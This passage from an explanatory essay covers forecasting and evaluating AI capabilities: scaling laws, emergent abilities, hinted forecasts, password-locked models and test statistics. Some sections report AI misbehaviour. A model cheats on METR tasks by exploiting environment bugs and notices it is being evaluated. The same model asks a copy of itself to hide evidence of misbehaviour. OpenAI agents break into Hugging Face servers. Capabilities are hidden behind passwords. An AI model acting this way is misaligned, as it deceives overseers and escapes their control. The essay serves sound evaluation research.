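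They can then look inside the network for activity that varies with the size of the debt, and replace it with the activity from a run in which the debt was different. As a control, they make random changes of the same size. If the schedule changes as the rule predicts in 45 of 50 trials, compared with four of 50 for the random changes, that would be strong evidence that the debt helps to cause the schedule. If changing the internal activity affects the schedule but changing the text does not, the model is using an internal count rather than the written one. If neither has an effect, the engineers may have looked in the wrong place, or the model may not use debts at all, and they should not credit it with the technique.

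Suppose the model does well at every step and the literature search finds aging but not the rule for passing on debt. The engineers could then say that the model adapted a known idea, added a rule that nobody is known to have described, and used the result to make its schedules. They should not yet say that it invented the rule, because some document in the training data may contain it. If the developer let them search all the training data and they didn't find the rule, invention would be the best explanation for it, but the idea of debt would still be an adaptation.

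## What learned methods mean for predicting deployed systems

The engineers in the scheduling example started from behaviour they had already seen. A company that deploys a model to customers has the harder problem of predicting how it will respond to requests nobody has tried. For ordinary software, much of the answer is in the code. The ten-line addition program can return digits or stop with an error, but it can't send an email, because no line in it does that. Bugs and unexpected inputs still cause surprises, such as a wrong sum in base eight, but otherwise the specification limits what the program will do.

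A training recipe sets no such bound, because it specifies the architecture, loss, data and rewards but not the methods that will result. Nobody could have learned from the recipe for Claude 3.5 Haiku that the model would add 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. If a trained model wasn't designed to do something, that is therefore a poor reason to think it can't, though it would be a good reason in the case of a program. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, an incident that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls unsettling.

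People still write a trained model's architecture and harness, and both limit what it can do. A model cannot send email if its harness gives it no way to, however it was trained. A network with 40 layers passes each token through only those 40 layers, so a longer calculation has to continue over several tokens. The architecture and harness restrict what the model can reach and how much it can compute, but they do not determine which methods it uses.

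The recipe also gives some idea of which abilities will improve fastest. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that AI should improve faster at mathematics than at other work because a problem can have a single correct answer and a formal proof is either valid or invalid, so results can be checked easily and reliably during training. Board games and video games had the same advantage. The evidence so far supports this. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its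 staff found none of the designs useful.

### What follows a trend

The pretraining loss is the most predictable thing about a language model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) traces this finding to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, which related the loss to the size of the model, the data and the computation. A simple version of such a scaling law is

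$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{a}{C^{\,b}},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, and $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times as much computation would cut the removable part by about 11%, and another factor of ten would cut what was left by 11% again. Developers can fit the curve to small, cheap models and read off the loss of a large one before they train it.

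Broad averages of ability also improve at a fairly regular rate. The best score on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Time horizons have grown exponentially, and METR (2026) found that the models of 2025 kept to the earlier trend. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes and judged it to be on-trend, although the plausible range ran from 75 to 350 minutes.

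The slope of a trend can change, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on months of access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, but warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't examine the case closely.

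Even a perfectly steady index would be little help in predicting performance on any one task. Two models can gain 15 points in the same year, one mainly by getting better at proofs and the other by getting better at finding bugs.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which appear suddenly at a certain scale rather than improving gradually. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness may come from the way researchers score the tests. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) still describes the question as open.

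Addition shows how scoring can produce a jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, these are the scores:

| Accuracy on each digit | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

As accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 70%, the model still gets nearly every sum wrong. The rise from 90% to 99% is less than half as large, but it takes the model from getting most sums wrong to getting most of them right. A plot of only whole-answer accuracy would therefore make the ability seem to appear suddenly.

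Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good account of what happens inside the model, but it is less useful for predicting the model's behaviour. A customer who needs the right total can't use one with only nine of its ten digits correct. The smooth measure also helps only if somebody plots it in advance. Nanda and colleagues could see the clock-face method forming before the test scores improved, but only because they already knew what to look for.

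### Forecasting single tasks

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved forecasts of performance on single tasks, but the forecasts are still not dependable. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers control the training closely, but frequently departs from them in realistic settings because scores are noisy and training pipelines differ. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from training compute and the context in the prompt, and its predictions were accurate for two sizes of Llama 2.

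*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that as models scale up, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on the rest. No single formula fits all three patterns, so the paper uses a neural network trained to forecast a model's performance from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. Like the models it forecasts, the network has the drawback that nobody wrote the rule it uses.

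Forecasts are worst for the abilities people most want to foresee. If every small model scores close to zero on a hard test, there is no trend to extend. To get round this, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave the small models help. In one version they put the first part of a worked solution into the prompt, and in another they put in the whole solution with some of its words hidden. Let $H$ be the share they revealed and $C$ the base-ten logarithm of the training computation. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling, they model accuracy as

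$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3.$$

Suppose the three constants are 2, 6 and -46. A model trained with $10^{20}$ operations then scores 0.2% without a hint, 4.7% with half the solution and 50% with all of it. A model trained with $10^{23}$ operations scores 50% without a hint. In this example, the full hint raises the score as much as training with a thousand times more computation, so results from small models with hints can help predict how a large model will perform without them.

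The researchers tried this on a series of models that differ only in scale. They used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict how one trained with $10^{23}$ would score on school word problems. The hints here were of a third kind, in which a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three collections of problems, hints that revealed part of a solution cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

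This is a large improvement, and a developer could use it to estimate when a model will acquire a dangerous ability that someone has already described. But van Adrichem and colleagues need problems whose answers they can check, and a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints. Nobody can write a hint for a task nobody has thought of, so the technique can't produce a list of the abilities a new model will have.

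### The elicitation gap

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, provided the model earned its score in the way the testers intended. A better prompt, a tool or a little training may raise the score. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a test and what someone could get it to do. This gap can be large even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, forcing the first word of a base model's answers made it better at competition mathematics, and a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

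The gap is hard to study because nobody knows a model's full ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden ability they knew. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

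"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, so it could ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French dictionary. The paper's password-locked models possessed skills in programming, mathematics and other tasks that they did not exhibit by default.

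Fine-tuning on a few good examples was usually enough to unlock the hidden capabilities. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

The results were worse without good demonstrations. After training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model often performed far worse than it did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests, such as one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The problem will grow as models become better than the people and systems that could demonstrate tasks for them.

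Rewarding correct answers without demonstrations recovered most of the programming ability. In mathematics it worked much less well when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which was so bad at the problems that there were few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to reveal an ability for the same reason it can fail to build one, which is part of why the dispute over RLVR is hard to settle.

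A password is also an unusually simple way to hide an ability, since the model had practised the skill shortly before and a simple condition switched it off. When the researchers locked small networks from the start of training instead of by fine-tuning, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Abilities that go unnoticed in ordinary models may be harder still to elicit. If a serious attempt to elicit an ability fails, that is evidence that the model lacks it, but how strong the evidence is depends on how good the attempt was.

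### No failures in 300 trials

Testers often report that a model never did something harmful. Suppose it would do so with probability $p$ on each trial, independently. The chance of seeing no case in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that we can't reject at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 trials, this gives 0.99%, so a clean result leaves open a rate of up to about 1%, or about 100 cases in 10,000 uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials. These limits assume the testers recognise every case. If they catch only half, 300 clean trials leave open a rate of up to about 2%.

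All of this assumes that real use resembles the test. Suppose the testers tried only short conversations, but 5% of real ones run for hours, and the model misbehaves in 40% of those. The overall rate is then 2%, or 200 cases in 10,000 uses. That is twice the supposed limit, even though the test found no misbehavior and the limit was calculated correctly.

A model may behave differently in deployment than in testing because customers ask for new things, or because it recognises when it is being tested. METR (2026) noted in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves differently in tests, adding more of them won't help predict what it does in deployment.

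### Three time horizons for one model

The same report shows what happens to a measurement when a model uses a method that the testers did not intend. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol its usual software tasks, but the model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task had ruled out. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

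| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same answers from the model. None of the three ways of treating cheating attempts is obviously right. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly, but nobody saw it try to. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a different skill. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

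METR, which normally counts cheating as failure, did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That was reasonable, but it meant judging the model by the pattern its predecessors had set. Evaluators using this approach would be slowest to notice a model that broke the pattern.

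### Forecasts missed in 2026

Understanding AI reports that a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was solved on 20 November. According to Zvi, Terence Tao had said 35 days earlier that it needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". A November 2025 copy of the forecasting site Metaculus puts the expected date at December 2059, though only 21 people had answered. Just before the announcement, the site's estimate was 2035. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, told AFP he "really did not see this coming at all".

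One surprise proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The direction of the other errors is better evidence. In October, Todd (2026) scored forecasts that he and others had made over the previous 18 months, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. On a stricter measure of time horizon, which requires success 80% of the time, most forecasters expected models to reach three hours by the end of the year, but models did so in April. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

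A single mistake about the pace of progress would produce most of these misses, so they are not independent. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team was also surprised by the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

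Not every forecast underestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, has turned out somewhat too fast. Its authors estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace it described. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on total output or employment.

The forecasts about mathematics also missed because they were about methods, and there is no list of the methods a system learned in training to check them against. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Tao, too, thought the Riemann hypothesis called for something that current systems lacked.

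### What each kind of evidence supports

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers and issue refunds. The shop's engineers can draw on the specification, tests, inspection of the network and records of real use, each of which supports different claims.

The specification supports claims about the parts that people programmed. If the payment software refuses any refund above €100, the engineers can tell by reading the code that the model will never pay out more than that at once. They can't say that it will never pay a customer who is owed nothing, or pay the same customer €100 fifty times, unless someone has also written rules against those payments.

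Testing lets the engineers estimate how often the system does something on requests like the ones they tried. After 300 trials without a wrong refund, the rate of wrong refunds on similar requests is probably below 1%. A test can also show that the model is able to do something, since one clear success under fair conditions is enough. Many failures only make it less likely that the model has the ability.

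The engineers can inspect the network to support claims about why the model decides as it does. If they change its internal record of the purchase date and the decision changes, the date matters. They might also discover that the model is more generous to polite customers, which their tests would have missed if every test message was polite. But inspection can seldom show that no other factor matters. Researchers have come close to showing this for small networks that only do arithmetic, but their accounts of commercial models still have large gaps.

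Monitoring provides evidence of what a system has already done, without relying on guesses about how customers will behave. METR says OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol revealed several incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI caught these, but said it might worry more if later models showed far less of this behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Testing before release can't rule that out, and outsiders would need deep access to the company's systems to investigate.

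Reviewers with extensive access can still disagree with a developer about its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The shop can at least measure how much its monitoring misses. If the engineers plant 100 wrong refunds in the records and the monitor flags 60, then a month in which it flags 12 real ones probably contained about 20.
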